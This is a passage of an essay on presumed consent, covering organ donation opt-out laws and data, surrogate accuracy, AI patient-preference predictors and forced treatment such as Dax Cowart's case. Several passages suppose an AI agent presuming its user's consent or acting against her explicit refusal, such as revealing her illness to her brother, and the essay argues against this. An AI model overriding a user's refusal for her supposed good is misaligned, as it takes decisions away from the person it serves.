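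A person's silence is much weaker grounds for donation in practice than in law. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) states that a donation under deemed consent still needs the family's support. In 2025/26, families withheld it in 602 of 1,092 such cases, or 55%. They also overruled 167 people who had said they wanted to donate. The service's *Annual Report on the Potential Donor Audit* (2025) lists 21 patients who had not consented themselves and whose relatives could not be traced. Donation could not proceed in any of these cases.

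In *Individual and family consent to organ and tissue donation*, Wilkinson calls this arrangement a double veto because the dead person and the family can each block a donation the other wanted. He thinks it is coherent if it has the best effects, or if the dead have only a right to refuse donation and no right to have their organs taken. The second defence fits Manson's account of consent, in which a refusal leaves a prohibition in place. The double veto is hard on the 167 people whose families overruled them, but nothing they had forbidden was done to their bodies.

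Families are also the main source of information about refusals. Of the 316 patients who had said no, fewer than 60 had put it on the register. Most of the others had told somebody, and staff learned of it from relatives. A hospital that checked only the register would have missed more than four in five of these refusals and presumed consent from many people who had refused. Some relatives may have invented or misremembered these conversations, and nobody can check. An AI agent that looks for a refusal only in its settings could make the same mistake if the user refused in a chat six months ago or told a colleague.

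The 55% does not measure how often the presumption misjudges people, because relatives also have reasons of their own. Families knew of a refusal by the patient in about a quarter of all 1,198 conversations that ended without consent in 2024/25. By comparison, 187 families said that the process would take too long, 108 felt that the patient had suffered enough, and 107 did not want surgery on the body. Another 144 did not know what the patient would have wanted.

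### Whether opt-out laws increase donation

*Does changing defaults save lives?* (2020) reviews experiments, comparisons between countries and studies of countries that changed their rules, and finds higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation under opt-out laws. In the best-known experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked Americans online whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% stayed in. Of those who had to choose without a default, 79% said yes. Most people therefore seem willing to donate, but the gap between 42% and 82% suggests that many accept whichever default they are given, so silence is weak evidence of what any one of them wants.

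Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret, because countries that pass such laws often also reorganise their hospitals. Austria's rate rose from 10.1 to 27.2 donors per million people after it adopted presumed consent, but it also trained full-time transplant coordinators in the same years. Spain is usually cited as the success case for opt-out, but its donation rate began to rise only about ten years after its law, when it built a national network of coordinators. The review also treats the law as one factor among many and recommends spending on hospitals.

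Comparing Wales with England avoids part of this problem, since the two share a transplant service and England kept its opt-in rule until 2020. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports* cite one such study, by Madden and colleagues (2020), which found that consent in Wales rose relative to England after the Welsh law began. England changed its own law two months into the Covid pandemic, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable. The independent evaluation led by McLaughlin (2024), *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act, 2019 in England*, combined consent figures with interviews of families and staff, and did not find the increase Parliament had hoped for.

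Since then consent has fallen almost everywhere in the UK. Between 2020/21, almost exactly the first year of England's law, and 2024/25, the rate fell from 68.6% to 58.6% in England and from 69.1% to 57.2% in Wales. The UK-wide rate was 57% in 2025/26. The laws probably didn't cause this. Northern Ireland's rate dropped from 78.9% to 64.9% while it still had an opt-in system, although it has only about a hundred of these conversations a year. In Australia, where people opt in, DonateLife's *The 2025 Australian donation and transplantation data is now available* reports a consent rate of 53%, down from 60% in 2018. The number of deceased donors in the UK has barely changed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) gives 1,397 for 2021/22 and 1,429 for 2025/26.

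Ireland's opt-out law took effect on 17 June 2025, too recently to provide much evidence. Mc Donagh (2026) reports in *Almost 65,000 people add names to opt-out register for organ donation* that 36,687 people registered a refusal in the first ten days. The Medical Independent reports 202 transplants for 2025, the lowest total in five years, but the law was in force for only about half of that year.

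How the hospital approaches the family seems to matter a great deal. In the UK audit for 2024/25, 63% of conversations ended in consent when a specialist donation nurse was present and 9% when no nurse was. The comparison overstates the nurses' effect, because in 48 of the 239 conversations without one, staff were only confirming a registered refusal or the family had already declined. Leaving those out raises the 9% to about 11%. Doctors may also be less likely to wait for a nurse when they expect a refusal. Even so, a gap this large makes it difficult to attribute a rise or fall of a few percentage points to a change in the law. An expert report published in 2026, summarised in NHS Blood and Transplant's *International experts advise on action to support more families to say yes*, recommends that hospitals make these nurses part of their own teams. The Welsh Government's *Hundreds of lives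 changed since Wales pioneered UK's first deemed consent law* credits the law with additional organs each year but says that it is no "silver bullet".

### Is silence consent?

Even if an opt-out law saves lives, it might do so without donors' consent. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, agrees with critics that consent cannot be presumed, because it is an act that a person has either performed or not, rather than an attitude. But he thinks opt-out systems don't need to presume consent, because failing to object can be a way of giving it, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections. On his view, silence counts as consent only if the government has made clear that it will be treated that way and opting out is not too burdensome.

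MacKay replies in *Opt-out and consent* that the people in the meeting know what their silence means. He imagines Peter, an Austrian who glanced at the government's advertisements without taking them in. Peter has no idea that he counts as a donor, so he has not authorised anything. Many real people are in his position. A European survey that MacKay cites found that only 28% of respondents knew their country's rules on donation. The figure was 19% in Austria and 21% in Spain, both opt-out countries.

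Saunders had answered that ignorance of the law is no excuse. MacKay points out that this principle is relevant to whether Peter's surgeons broke the law, not to whether Peter agreed to anything. He seems to be right. *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent* (Saunders, 2023) offers a better reply. Some critics want to make everyone choose yes or no, but if the public knows as little as the surveys suggest, an explicit yes will be uninformed too. If a campaign could inform people well enough to make an explicit yes valid, it might do the same for silence.

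The Dutch letters come closest to meeting MacKay's demand, because each person gets two personal warnings and twelve weeks to respond. Somebody who reads them and does nothing has arguably consented, but somebody who throws them away unopened is in much the same position as Peter. The register doesn't show whether a person read the letters, which may be why it records "no objection" and not "yes".

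### The rule that makes the fewest mistakes

In *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, Gill (2004) defends presumed consent without claiming that silence is consent. Every policy will sometimes get people's wishes wrong. An opt-in system fails to use the organs of some people who wanted to donate, and an opt-out system removes organs from some people who didn't. Gill thinks these mistakes are equally bad and that we should choose the policy that makes fewer of them. Presumed consent makes fewer because most people are willing to donate.

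MacKay explains how Gill reaches this result. Under what Gill calls the non-interference model, nobody may touch a person's body without explicit permission. Gill accepts this for competent people but thinks it makes no sense for the brain-dead, because doctors have to do something with the body. For them he uses the respect-for-wishes model, under which we should treat the body as the person would have wanted.

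Suppose 700 people in a population of 1,000 would like to donate and 300 would not. 350 of the willing have signed up, and 100 of the unwilling have registered a refusal. An opt-out system makes fewer mistakes here, because it takes organs from the 200 unwilling people who never registered a refusal, while an opt-in system fails the 350 willing people who never signed up.

This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad. If taking organs from an unwilling person is *k* times as bad as wasting those of a willing one, presuming consent is the better policy only when the share of willing people among the silent is above *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% if the mistakes are equally bad and 75% if taking organs from an unwilling person is three times as bad. Most of us would rather miss a chance to donate than have our organs taken against our wishes, so the higher figure is more plausible.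 The share of willing people may also vary within a population. In the UK audit, families of white patients agreed in 63% of cases and families of patients from ethnic minorities in 33%. Family consent is a poor measure of what the patients wanted, but a presumption that suits the majority could be wrong for most members of a minority.

MacKay mainly objects that Gill starts too late, since a register exists to collect people's wishes while they are alive and can still answer. MacKay compares this to the case of a surgeon whose patient, Kim, may need blood during an operation. Many people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses, and the surgeon doesn't know whether Kim is one. He should ask her beforehand rather than wait until she is unconscious and then work out what most patients would want, because asking takes little effort, the question may well arise, and the answer probably matters to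 her.

Gill's argument would not justify overriding registered refusals unless more than half of them misstated what people wanted. In the example, a policy that ignored the 100 registered refusals would take organs from all 300 unwilling people instead of 200, which by Gill's own standard is worse than an ordinary opt-out system. More than half of the refusals could be wrong if, for example, a badly designed form led most people who wanted to say yes to tick "no". But those people never meant to refuse, so correcting their entries would be explaining a refusal away, and the obvious way to do that is to write to them and ask.

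Two features of the argument put it even further out of reach for an AI agent. It counts what people wish and takes no account of what would be good for them, so an agent's calculation that its user would benefit has no place in the sum. And it applies only to people who can no longer decide. For a competent adult, Gill keeps the rule that requires explicit permission. (How accurately anyone can predict an individual's wishes is a separate question, which researchers have tested directly.)

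### A duty to donate

Saunders's earlier paper, *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, makes a different argument, based on Estlund's idea that a wrongful refusal may be void. Saunders argues that organs are of little use to the dead and can save several lives, so most people have a duty to donate and would be wrong to withhold consent. It therefore doesn't matter that they never gave it. Saunders compares this with inheritance. A person may leave her estate to whomever she likes, but if she makes no will, it goes to her next of kin, and nobody has to guess what she wanted.

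Saunders does not extend his argument to people who have explicitly refused. In his view, some of them have a good reason, such as a belief that they must be buried whole to reach the afterlife, and so have no duty to donate. Others are merely squeamish, and he compares them to someone who lets a child drown to keep his clothes dry. He still thinks surgeons must not take their organs, because a right over one's body includes a right to use it badly.

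Potts, Verheijde and colleagues, in *Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation*, object that the argument fits mandatory donation better than an opt-out system. This is a real weakness, because if the duty is strong enough to make a silent person's lack of consent irrelevant, it isn't obvious why ticking a box should make consent necessary again. Saunders repeats in *Normative consent and organ donation* (2011) that an explicit denial may still be binding, and the comparison with wills shows that a default can coexist with a right to reject it. But then the right to refuse alone protects people, and the duty to donate justifies the default, so calling the result "normative consent" adds little. OPTN/UNOS (2016), the American transplant network, more plainly describes organ recovery "without requirements for explicit consent or authorization" in its ethics paper.

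### Organ conscription

Some philosophers would let surgeons take usable organs from everyone who dies, whatever the person had said, a conclusion that Potts and colleagues meant as a criticism. In the UK in 2025/26, 434 people died waiting for a transplant, and another 899 came off the list because their health had worsened. The dead feel no pain and don't need their organs. Societies already compel living people to pay taxes and sit on juries, and coroners can order a post-mortem examination, which also involves cutting the body open and removing organs, without asking anyone's permission. Taking organs from everyone would share the burden equally and spare relatives a decision just after a death.

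This is a serious argument, and its defenders already know that the person refused, so critics have to show that her refusal still counts after death. They can say that people have interests that outlast them, as we assume when we carry out a will, and that someone who expects eternal damnation if her organs are taken would spend her life in fear of what surgeons will do. A practical objection is that most of the lost donations could be recovered without overriding any patient's refusal. Of the 1,198 British conversations in 2024/25 that ended without consent, 316 concerned patients who had refused. In the other 882, the patient had said yes or had said nothing.

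The National Academies' *Organ Donation* (2006) distinguishes presumed consent, which is based on the individual's wishes, from routine removal, which is based on society's authority over dead bodies or on an enforceable duty to provide organs. Routine removal does not depend on anyone having agreed, even in the milder forms that let people opt out. Under conscription, which allows no opt-out, surgeons would take organs from willing and unwilling people alike, so they would have no reason to predict who was willing. They would be overriding refusals, and a parliament that wanted this would have to vote for it openly.

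The justification for presuming consent to organ donation is also that other people need the organs to survive. This does not support an agent acting against a refusal for the refuser's own good. The woman's brother loses something if he never learns that she is ill, but nobody has a claim on her secret comparable to a patient's claim on a kidney that its owner can no longer use.

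## Tests of how well relatives and AI models predict a patient's wishes

A doctor treating an unconscious patient has to decide what that one person would want, whereas an opt-out law only has to suit most people. The doctor usually asks the patient's family. Researchers have tested how often families predict the patient's wishes correctly, and whether computer programs can do better. An AI agent that presumed its user's consent would make the same kind of guess, often from the same kinds of data, such as old messages and records of past choices.

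### How surrogates should decide

If the patient left instructions that cover her situation, the surrogate should follow them. Otherwise the surrogate uses substituted judgment, or goes by her best interests if nobody knows enough about her for that. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. Accuracy tests can only help with the factual question.

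The order varies between legal systems. Most American states rank relatives by closeness when a patient has not named a surrogate, and tell the surrogate to use substituted judgment. The Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025) describes a similar order, in which relatives or legal representatives work out the presumed wishes of a patient who left no living will, but doctors act in her best interests if an emergency leaves no time for this. In England and Wales, the standard is always the patient's best interests, and her wishes are part of the evidence of what those are.

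Surrogates don't always follow the official standard of choosing what the patient would have wanted. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, five of whom said they had based them on the patient's best interests. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own.

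Sometimes patients have already said what they want, but their medical records don't reflect it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in several hospitals in which the orders in the medical record agreed with patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. Accurate records would help these patients more than improved predictions of their wishes.

### How often relatives are right

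Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether her surrogate guessed correctly, so researchers use imaginary situations. They might ask a patient whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if it stopped while she was in a coma after a stroke, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake. They then separately ask her relative to predict her answer.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. The review covered 16 studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers, mostly about life-sustaining treatment. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those the law would have picked, and several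 studies found that doctors were less accurate than either. Families may be less accurate in real decisions, because they are under stress and have to understand the medical facts.

An overall figure like this doesn't show which patients the surrogates got wrong, but *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013) gives enough detail to find out. The researchers interviewed 200 emergency patients at the University of Michigan, none of whom had come in with a stroke, and the relatives or friends who had come with them. Each patient imagined having a stroke and considered four offers: a drug that dissolves clots, a procedure to remove the clot, a standard trial of an experimental treatment, and a trial that would assign more patients to whichever treatment was working better. A patient who declined the drug would get no treatment, and one who declined any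 of the other offers would get the drug.

| Offer | Patients who declined | Surrogates who predicted this | Overall agreement | Agreement if every surrogate had given the patients' commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 5 | 1 (20%) | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure | 181 | 172 (95%) | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard trial | 157 | 139 (89%) | 74% | 78.5% |
| Adaptive trial | 84 | 41 (49%) | 49% | 58% |

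Surrogates agreed with patients about the drug 96% of the time, but four of the five patients who refused it had a surrogate who would have accepted it for them. Five people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the example shows that surrogates can predict nearly all patients' wishes correctly and still be wrong about most of those who refuse. Surrogates predicted refusals well for the procedure, which most patients refused, but they identified only 2 of the 19 patients who wanted it.

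The last column gives the score for guessing the most common answer for every patient. This score is higher than the surrogates' in every case, although they couldn't have known in advance which answer that would be.

Surrogates don't consistently err towards too much treatment or too little. Four surrogates wrongly said yes to the drug and four wrongly said no. For both trials, surrogates more often turned down a place the patient wanted than accepted one she didn't. But Bryant and colleagues cite earlier research on intensive care trials, in which the rate of surrogates consenting when the patient would not have was 16% for a low-risk study and 20.3% for a high-risk one.

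The surrogates' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their certainty about the patient's answer at 8.4 on average for the drug and 7.5 for the adaptive trial, but their agreement with patients fell by almost half from the drug to the trial.

Shalowitz and colleagues found that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no overall difference to surrogates' accuracy, though some individual studies did find a benefit. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about patients who might lose their mental abilities, lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In another, from 1997, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such talks seem only to make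 surrogates less likely to say that they don't know what the patient wants. Similarly, an AI agent that has exchanged thousands of messages with its user may be more willing to answer for her without being any more accurate.

### Whether the patient would still say the same

People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stay stable, but roughly 30% of patients change theirs in ways that are hard to predict. Thinking through details can be enough to change a person's preferences. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people tried out an AI agent designed to learn their wishes and speak for them later. Over five scenarios, nine of them revised at least one preference they had given it.

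If 30% of patients change their minds and a good predictor is right 70% of the time, that doesn't show that the prediction is as reliable as an old refusal. The 30% counts people, some of whom may have changed only one answer out of several. Predictors are also usually tested on what someone says now, which is easier to match than what she will say in two years. If changes are unpredictable, no one can tell which patients will change their minds, but knowing that some do is a good reason to ask again while the person can answer.

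Patients may also care who decides. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first once they learned that relatives often don't know what they want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates, of whom 21 liked the idea of a computer prediction, but a common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide. Neither group can safely assume that the other agrees, so a patient who wants her family to have some freedom needs to tell them how much.

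### From opinion surveys to a model of one person

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether predicting a patient's wishes requires knowing the patient. They took a simple rule from opinion surveys, one of which had found that 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it gives her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates beat their usual 68%. Because the rule treats all patients alike, it is bound to be wrong about anyone whose wishes are unusual.

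In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" based on this idea. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would ask many people what they would want in various medical situations and record their age, gender, education, religion and other characteristics. A statistical model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want.

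Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper proposes a personalised version called the P4. Developers would fine-tune an existing language model, meaning train it further, on text by or about one person. This could include her emails, blog posts, medical records, conversations with doctors and answers to questionnaires, and perhaps her shopping and browsing history. Doctors could then ask the model what she would want. It would also predict how she would like other people to make the decision and how certain she would be.

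The paper opens with a 26-year-old woman, S, in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on surveys might show that most women of her age and background would not want it, while a P4 using her own writing might predict that she would.

### Tests of the predictors

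*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) reports the first working test of a machine-learning predictor. Three models used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One used basic facts such as age, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and the third also used data about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

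But most people in this survey want resuscitation. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, which uses a somewhat different sample from the Swiss survey, reports a share of 65.2%. Guessing "yes" for everyone would therefore be right about 65% of the time, and the best model is only five or six percentage points more accurate.

In the same article, only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old is very unlikely to survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjusting for social, regional and health differences. This is a correlation, and well-informed people may differ in other ways. Still, a predictor trained on these answers would learn what people want while they overestimate how well the treatment works, and an agent could not assume that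 its user would be more willing to accept treatment if she were better informed.

Tests of language models have given similar accuracy, though on easier material. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* gave GPT-4, now an old model, sample choices from 50 synthetic cancer patients and asked it to predict their other choices. It was right 70.5% of the time. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten and then levelled off. Because the patients were synthetic, the result shows how well the model can continue a pattern of choices, but is weaker evidence of how well it would predict the choices of real people with mixed feelings.

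A conference poster, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), tested GPT-4 on individual patients' choices in a study of kidney or urinary disease. The model's stated confidence was 75.6 after one sample choice and about 79 after three or five. The researchers warn that the prompt's wording can affect performance and that they still need to test whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

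The most impressive figure comes from outside medicine. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, describe a project that built simulations of 1,052 real people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched the people's answers to a social survey about 85% as often as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations match only 68%. Earp and colleagues rightly suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the simulations were less accurate than that.

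As of April 2026, no one had tested a full P4. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes the version its researchers are developing as a "patient co-pilot", which learns what matters to a patient by taking her through different scenarios. She can correct it because she can still answer.

### Objections to predictors

Critics of the original predictor object that it reduces a patient to statistics about her group. Those statistics may also misrepresent what the group wants. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of long-standing mistrust. A model trained on these orders could treat a patient's distrust of hospitals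 as a wish for aggressive treatment.

One reply is to use the person's own data, as a P4 would. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes using predictions to help decide what is in the patient's best interests. Impersonal information seems less objectionable there, since doctors already rely on statistics to judge what is good for a patient. But predictions used this way no longer stand in for the patient's own judgement, so they can't support presuming her consent.

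Personal data may not solve the problem either. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss predictor, warned that a fine-tuned model might revert to the views most common in its original training data even when the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can adjust how strongly the personal data count, and that only experiments can settle the matter. They are right that the question is empirical. It matters most for people who refuse something that most others accept, because a model that drifts towards the majority will wrongly predict that they would consent.

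Starke and Jox also argue that respecting someone's autonomy requires understanding her reasons, which a language model can't do. Earp and colleagues reply with the example of a grandfather who wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family can respect this wish without knowing his reasons. Earp and colleagues add that a P4 could point to evidence, such as a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke.

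The reply works for the grandfather because he told his family what he wanted. A prediction lacks that authority, so people need to see the evidence for it. A language model can also produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, and that reason may have little to do with how it reached its prediction. A quotation that relatives can check is therefore more useful than a fluent explanation.

A person's old writing may not reflect what she wants now. People post flattering versions of themselves online, and illness or a religious conversion can change what they value. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives also rely on old memories, and that a P4 could use messages written after the patient last saw her family. This is a fair answer when the patient is unconscious and all the evidence is old, but a poor one when a user refused something this morning, because everything else the agent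 knows about her is older than that refusal.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states the objection as a dilemma. Roughly, if someone's files contain good evidence of what she wanted, people can read it themselves, and if they don't, a model trained on them has little to go on. This leaves out the case where thousands of messages each contain a faint clue and no relative has time to read them all. But a person's explicit refusal is already good evidence of what she wants.

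### When a prediction contradicts a refusal

None of these proposals would have doctors override a refusal because a computer predicts that the patient would have agreed. Shalowitz and colleagues would have clinicians look first for evidence of the patient's own wishes and use a prediction only when those are unknown. Earp and colleagues wrote in 2024 that using a P4 presupposes that there isn't enough advance information to settle the patient's preferences directly. They would also let people refuse to have a predictor or forbid the use of particular data. They left open what should happen if the prediction differs from a relative's judgment.

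Someone has to judge what counts as "enough", because a refusal may be vague, very old or about a different treatment. In those cases a prediction might help interpret what the patient meant. The law already requires someone to decide whether a refusal covers the situation and whether the patient had capacity when she made it, and a high predicted chance that she would agree doesn't settle either question.

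In their 2026 paper, however, Earp and colleagues answer the philosopher Ben Schwan with a proposal that could lead doctors to override some clear refusals. They write that a P4 should identify the treatment that best fits a person's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose differently. They say doctors shouldn't rule out medicine through a drip merely because a "morbid fear of needles" kept the patient from agreeing to it while she had capacity. The example closely resembles Enoch's man who fears needles and then faints.

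This is an appealing view of what is good for the patient, but a predictor that follows it no longer predicts what she would choose. Its answer therefore can't show that she would consent, and she may have already made her actual choice clear.

It also undermines the evidence for the predictor's accuracy. Earp and colleagues would test a P4 by comparing its predictions with what competent people say they would want in imagined scenarios. If the model predicts "yes" and the person says "no", the model is wrong by that test. But if the aim is to find the person's deeper values, the model's defenders can say that it was right and the person refused out of fear. Without an independent way to tell which refusals came from fear, no refusal could count against the model.

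An agent could reason the same way about the woman who is keeping her illness from her brother, and conclude from her old messages that telling him fits her values better than following her instruction does. But she might hate secrets and still keep this one because her brother has just become a father.

### Accuracy among the people who refused

Imagine 1,000 people with the same wishes as the Swiss respondents, so that 652 want resuscitation and 348 don't. A model that is right about 70.6% of them makes 706 correct predictions. It could do so in very different ways:

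| | Correct about those who want it | Correct about those who don't | Would be resuscitated against their wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 620 of 652 | 86 of 348 | 262 |
| Model B | 500 of 652 | 206 of 348 | 142 |

Both models have the same accuracy, but if doctors followed the predictions, they would resuscitate 120 more people against their wishes with model A than with the other model. Readers can't tell from a published accuracy of 70.6% which of these models researchers have built, so researchers should report separately how often a predictor is right about people who would refuse.

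That would be enough to choose between predictors for unconscious patients whose wishes nobody knows. But an agent facing an actual refusal would need to know how often the prediction is a better guide than the refusal when the two conflict. As the earlier calculations showed, a refusal should lower the agent's estimate, and many of an overconfident agent's worst mistakes will involve people who refuse.

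The existing studies use the person's own answer as the standard of correctness, so they count any prediction that contradicts a refusal as wrong. Every predictor would score 0% on those predictions, however good it was. The studies therefore can't show how often a predictor is right in such cases, and an accuracy of 70%, or even 95%, is no reason to believe it over the person whose answers it was meant to match.

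Researchers could run a more direct test with people who can still speak for themselves. They would record a model's confidence before each person made a real decision, then follow those who refused even though the model had been, say, at least 90% sure they would agree. No one would act on the prediction. Later, in a calm setting, someone with no stake in the answer would give these people any missing information and ask again. The researchers would count how many changed their answer.

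Researchers would need to ask the same questions of people who had agreed and people whose refusal the model had predicted. Some people give in when asked twice, and others change their minds, so a change of answer would support the model only if it was more common among people who had refused when the model predicted they would agree. Researchers should also report whether the model's mistakes mainly affect particular groups, and how many people declined to discuss the matter again.

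Such a study would have to be large. If 5% of people refuse and the model confidently predicts agreement for a fifth of them, researchers would need 20,000 people to find 200 useful cases. If about half of those 200 changed their answer, the margin of error would still be roughly seven percentage points.

Suppose the study found that 80% of these people withdrew their refusal. The researchers would have obtained their permission by asking for it. The other 20% would have refused twice, though the model's confidence had been just as high for them.

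## What people treated against their will said afterwards

Anyone who overrides a person's refusal for that person's own good can predict that the person will be thankful later. Doctors have treated thousands of people by force, mostly in psychiatric hospitals, and researchers have later asked some of them what they think about it.

### Dax Cowart

On 25 July 1973, Dax Cowart, a 25-year-old former Air Force pilot, was looking at land in East Texas with his father. Neither knew that a pipeline was leaking propane around their parked car. When Cowart tried to start the engine, a spark set off an explosion. He ran almost half a mile through the flames, met a farmer and asked him for a gun, according to The New York Times' *Dax Cowart, Who Suffered for Patients’ Rights, Dies at 71* (2019). Cowart's father died in an ambulance.

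The fire burned about two thirds of Cowart's body. He lost his sight and nearly all of his fingers. Hospital staff disinfected the burns by lowering him into a tank of bleach solution, which he said felt like alcohol on raw flesh even after heavy doses of morphine. He repeatedly asked them to stop treatment and let him die. His mother consented on his behalf, and the treatment went on for 14 months.

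*Why Dax's Case Still Matters* (Parsi and Winslade, 2019) describes two points at which Cowart's treatment might have ended. At a rehabilitation hospital in Houston, the doctor accepted his refusal, but his mother and the family's lawyer took him to a burn unit in Galveston. The doctors there asked a psychiatrist, Robert White, to examine him so that they could treat him as incompetent. White found him "not in the least incompetent or mentally ill", but the doctors treated him anyway.

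Charles Baxter, who oversaw much of Cowart's care in Dallas, later said he hadn't believed Cowart really wanted to die. He compared Cowart to a child who doesn't want an injection but holds out his arm for it. Mary O'Brien did hold out her arm to the ship's surgeon, but Cowart fought the staff as hard as he could. He also asked for a telephone to call a lawyer, and the staff told him that patients couldn't use one.

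After Cowart left hospital, he was depressed and slept badly for years, and he twice tried to kill himself. His life improved about seven years after the explosion, when White helped him to sleep. He graduated from law school in 1986, won a $7.5 million verdict for a paralysed client, learned karate, wrote poetry and married. In *Confronting Death* (Cowart and Burt, 1998), a public conversation with the law professor Robert Burt, Cowart said that he was happier than most people. He also admitted that he had been wrong to think his life would not be worth living.

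Someone in the audience asked whether he was now glad that the doctors had fought his request. He said no. He was grateful for their good intentions but not for the treatment. Several times a year he asked himself whether he would still want the freedom to refuse, knowing how well his life had turned out, and the answer was always yes. He had refused mainly because of the pain, which his later happiness did not lessen. He thought the doctors could have controlled it much better.

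Cowart enjoyed a life that would have ended if the doctors had obeyed him, but he could consistently think that nobody had the right to make him go through the treatment. Similarly, a woman can love the flat she bought with an inheritance from her aunt without being glad that her aunt died.

The doctors also had an alternative to force. When a medical student who visited every day asked Cowart why he was refusing an operation on his hands, he said that earlier surgery had hurt too much. The director of the burn unit then promised him as much pain relief as was safe, Cowart agreed to the operation, and the director kept his word. Burt argued that doctors should always have time for such conversations before they accept a refusal. Cowart was willing to give them a day if the patient was in pain like his, and perhaps weeks or months otherwise, but he worried that doctors would always take the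 maximum.

Other burn patients see things differently. *Getting Past Dax* (Gerrek, 2018) describes Andrea Rubin, who was burned over 58% of her body in a car fire in 2014. While she lay sedated for about two months, her friends begged the doctors to let her die, but her father agreed to treatment. Rubin says her friends were right about what she would have wanted, but that the doctors would have been wrong to let her die. She doubts that anyone with such injuries can make that decision in the first weeks.

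Rubin's case is good evidence that not every burn patient would agree with Cowart, but it is weaker evidence for overriding a refusal, because she never refused treatment. The friends apparently predicted her wishes correctly, and she is glad that nobody acted on their prediction. Gerrek also cites interviews with burn survivors. None of them thought that stopping treatment would have been right for them, though two thought the choice belonged to the patient. Parsi and Winslade say that only six survivors were interviewed, and that Rubin had much better pain relief than Cowart.

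### The thank-you theory

In the 1970s, American states were increasingly limiting compulsory psychiatric treatment to people who were dangerous. The psychiatrist Alan Stone thought that this left out people who badly needed help. In 1975 he proposed what he called the "thank you" theory, on which doctors may treat a patient by force if she is likely to be grateful once she recovers. He set out roughly five conditions:

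1. The person has a severe mental illness.
2. Without treatment, she will probably suffer major distress.
3. An effective treatment is available.
4. The illness impairs her ability to decide about treatment, and so produces the refusal.
5. A reasonable person would accept the treatment, given its risks and benefits.

The theory would not have justified treating Cowart, because White found him competent. It might also have made little difference to who ended up in hospital. *An empirical comparison of the stone and dangerousness criteria for civil commitment* reports that of 35 patients who met Stone's conditions, 32 also met the criteria already in force in Massachusetts.

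None of the five conditions requires a doctor to predict whether a particular patient will be thankful. The fifth depends on what a reasonable person would accept, and Stone expected gratitude to follow. Finding out whether it does requires asking the patients.

### What the follow-up studies found

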